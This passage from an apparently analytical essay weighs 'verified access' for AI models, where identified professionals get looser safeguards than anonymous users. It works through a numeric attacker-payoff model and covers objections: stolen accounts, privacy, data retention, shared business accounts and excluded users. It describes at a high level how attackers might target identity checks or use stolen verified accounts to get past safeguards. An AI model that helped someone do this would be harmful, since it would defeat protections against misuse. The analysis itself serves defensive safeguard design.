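A developer can make identities harder to obtain for everyone, or require proof of identity only for sensitive capabilities. Under the second approach, verified access, anonymous users get strict safeguards, and people who show who they are and why they need a capability get looser ones. A verified toxicologist can then get an answer that the developer refuses to an anonymous user who sends the same request.

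Anthropic's exemptions for trusted customers and its verification programmes for security professionals are examples of verified access. Such access could also support the claim, which OpenAI's framework allows, that the people with access won't misuse the model. But a developer would need more evidence than proof of identity, since a person with a valid passport may still want to do harm.

In the example with light, medium and strict safeguards, the strict ones put a burden of 15 on honest users. Suppose that 12 of the 15 falls on professionals who could verify themselves, at a combined burden of 1, and then use the model with light safeguards. The burden on honest users would fall to 4. Strict safeguards would still deter an attacker with a prize of 50, so the developer would lose 4 instead of 15.

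But he might try to get a verified account. Behind light safeguards he succeeds 60 per cent of the time with an effort of 2, so if the account costs him $e$, he expects to gain

$$0.6\times 50-2-e=28-e$$

With verified access, the attacker targets the identity check instead of the classifier. He attacks if he can get a verified account for less than 28, and the developer then loses 64, compared with the 15 she would have lost with strict safeguards for everyone.

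Knowing who the user is can restore some of the deterrence that anonymity removed. If monitoring catches half of all attackers, and an attacker caught under his own name would lose 20, his expected gain falls to $18-e$, so the identity check doesn't have to be as hard to pass. This works only if the developer keeps monitoring users after they pass the check.

### Objections to linking and identification

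Stolen accounts undo much of this benefit. If an attacker uses someone else's verified account, the investigation leads first to the account's owner, and the attacker's expected gain may go back up to $28-e$. A stolen account also comes with an honest history, so a developer who trusts established accounts more would also trust the thief more. The developer can ask for fresh proof of identity when an account starts behaving differently, but this would also affect honest users who change jobs or research topics.

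Privacy is a more basic objection. People ask chatbots about their health, their legal problems and their politics, and many would ask less freely if the developer kept their requests under their legal names. A leak or a government demand for the records could expose them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy, but their measure of the burden on honest users counts only refused requests. A defence could stay within their limit on that burden and still drive away people who don't want to be tracked.

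The developer could keep less data. The watchman in La Malfa and colleagues' proof needs only one bit for each dangerous piece, so in principle she could delete the conversations and keep only those bits. That record would still be sensitive, because it would list the dangerous topics someone had asked about. It would also be hard to challenge, because a user who believed the system had misread a question could no longer point to the question.

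Some business customers use AI services on the condition that the developer doesn't retain their data. A stateful safeguard then has no record of a conversation after it ends. The customer could run the monitoring itself, but the developer would have to trust it to do so properly. A customer may also send requests from thousands of users through one account. Harmless questions from different people could then look like parts of one attack, and banning the account would cut off every user. The developer could ask the customer to send a separate code for each user, to tell them apart without learning their names.

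Identity checks also exclude honest people who lack suitable documents. If 5 per cent of 10,000 honest users can't pass a check, requiring it for every account excludes 500. If only 2 per cent of users need a sensitive capability, and they are no more likely than others to lack documents, requiring the check for that capability alone excludes about 10. This is a good reason to limit identity checks to capabilities that could cause severe harm. Those 10 people may have as good a reason for access as anyone who passes, so the developer needs another way to verify them, such as a reference from an employer or a university.
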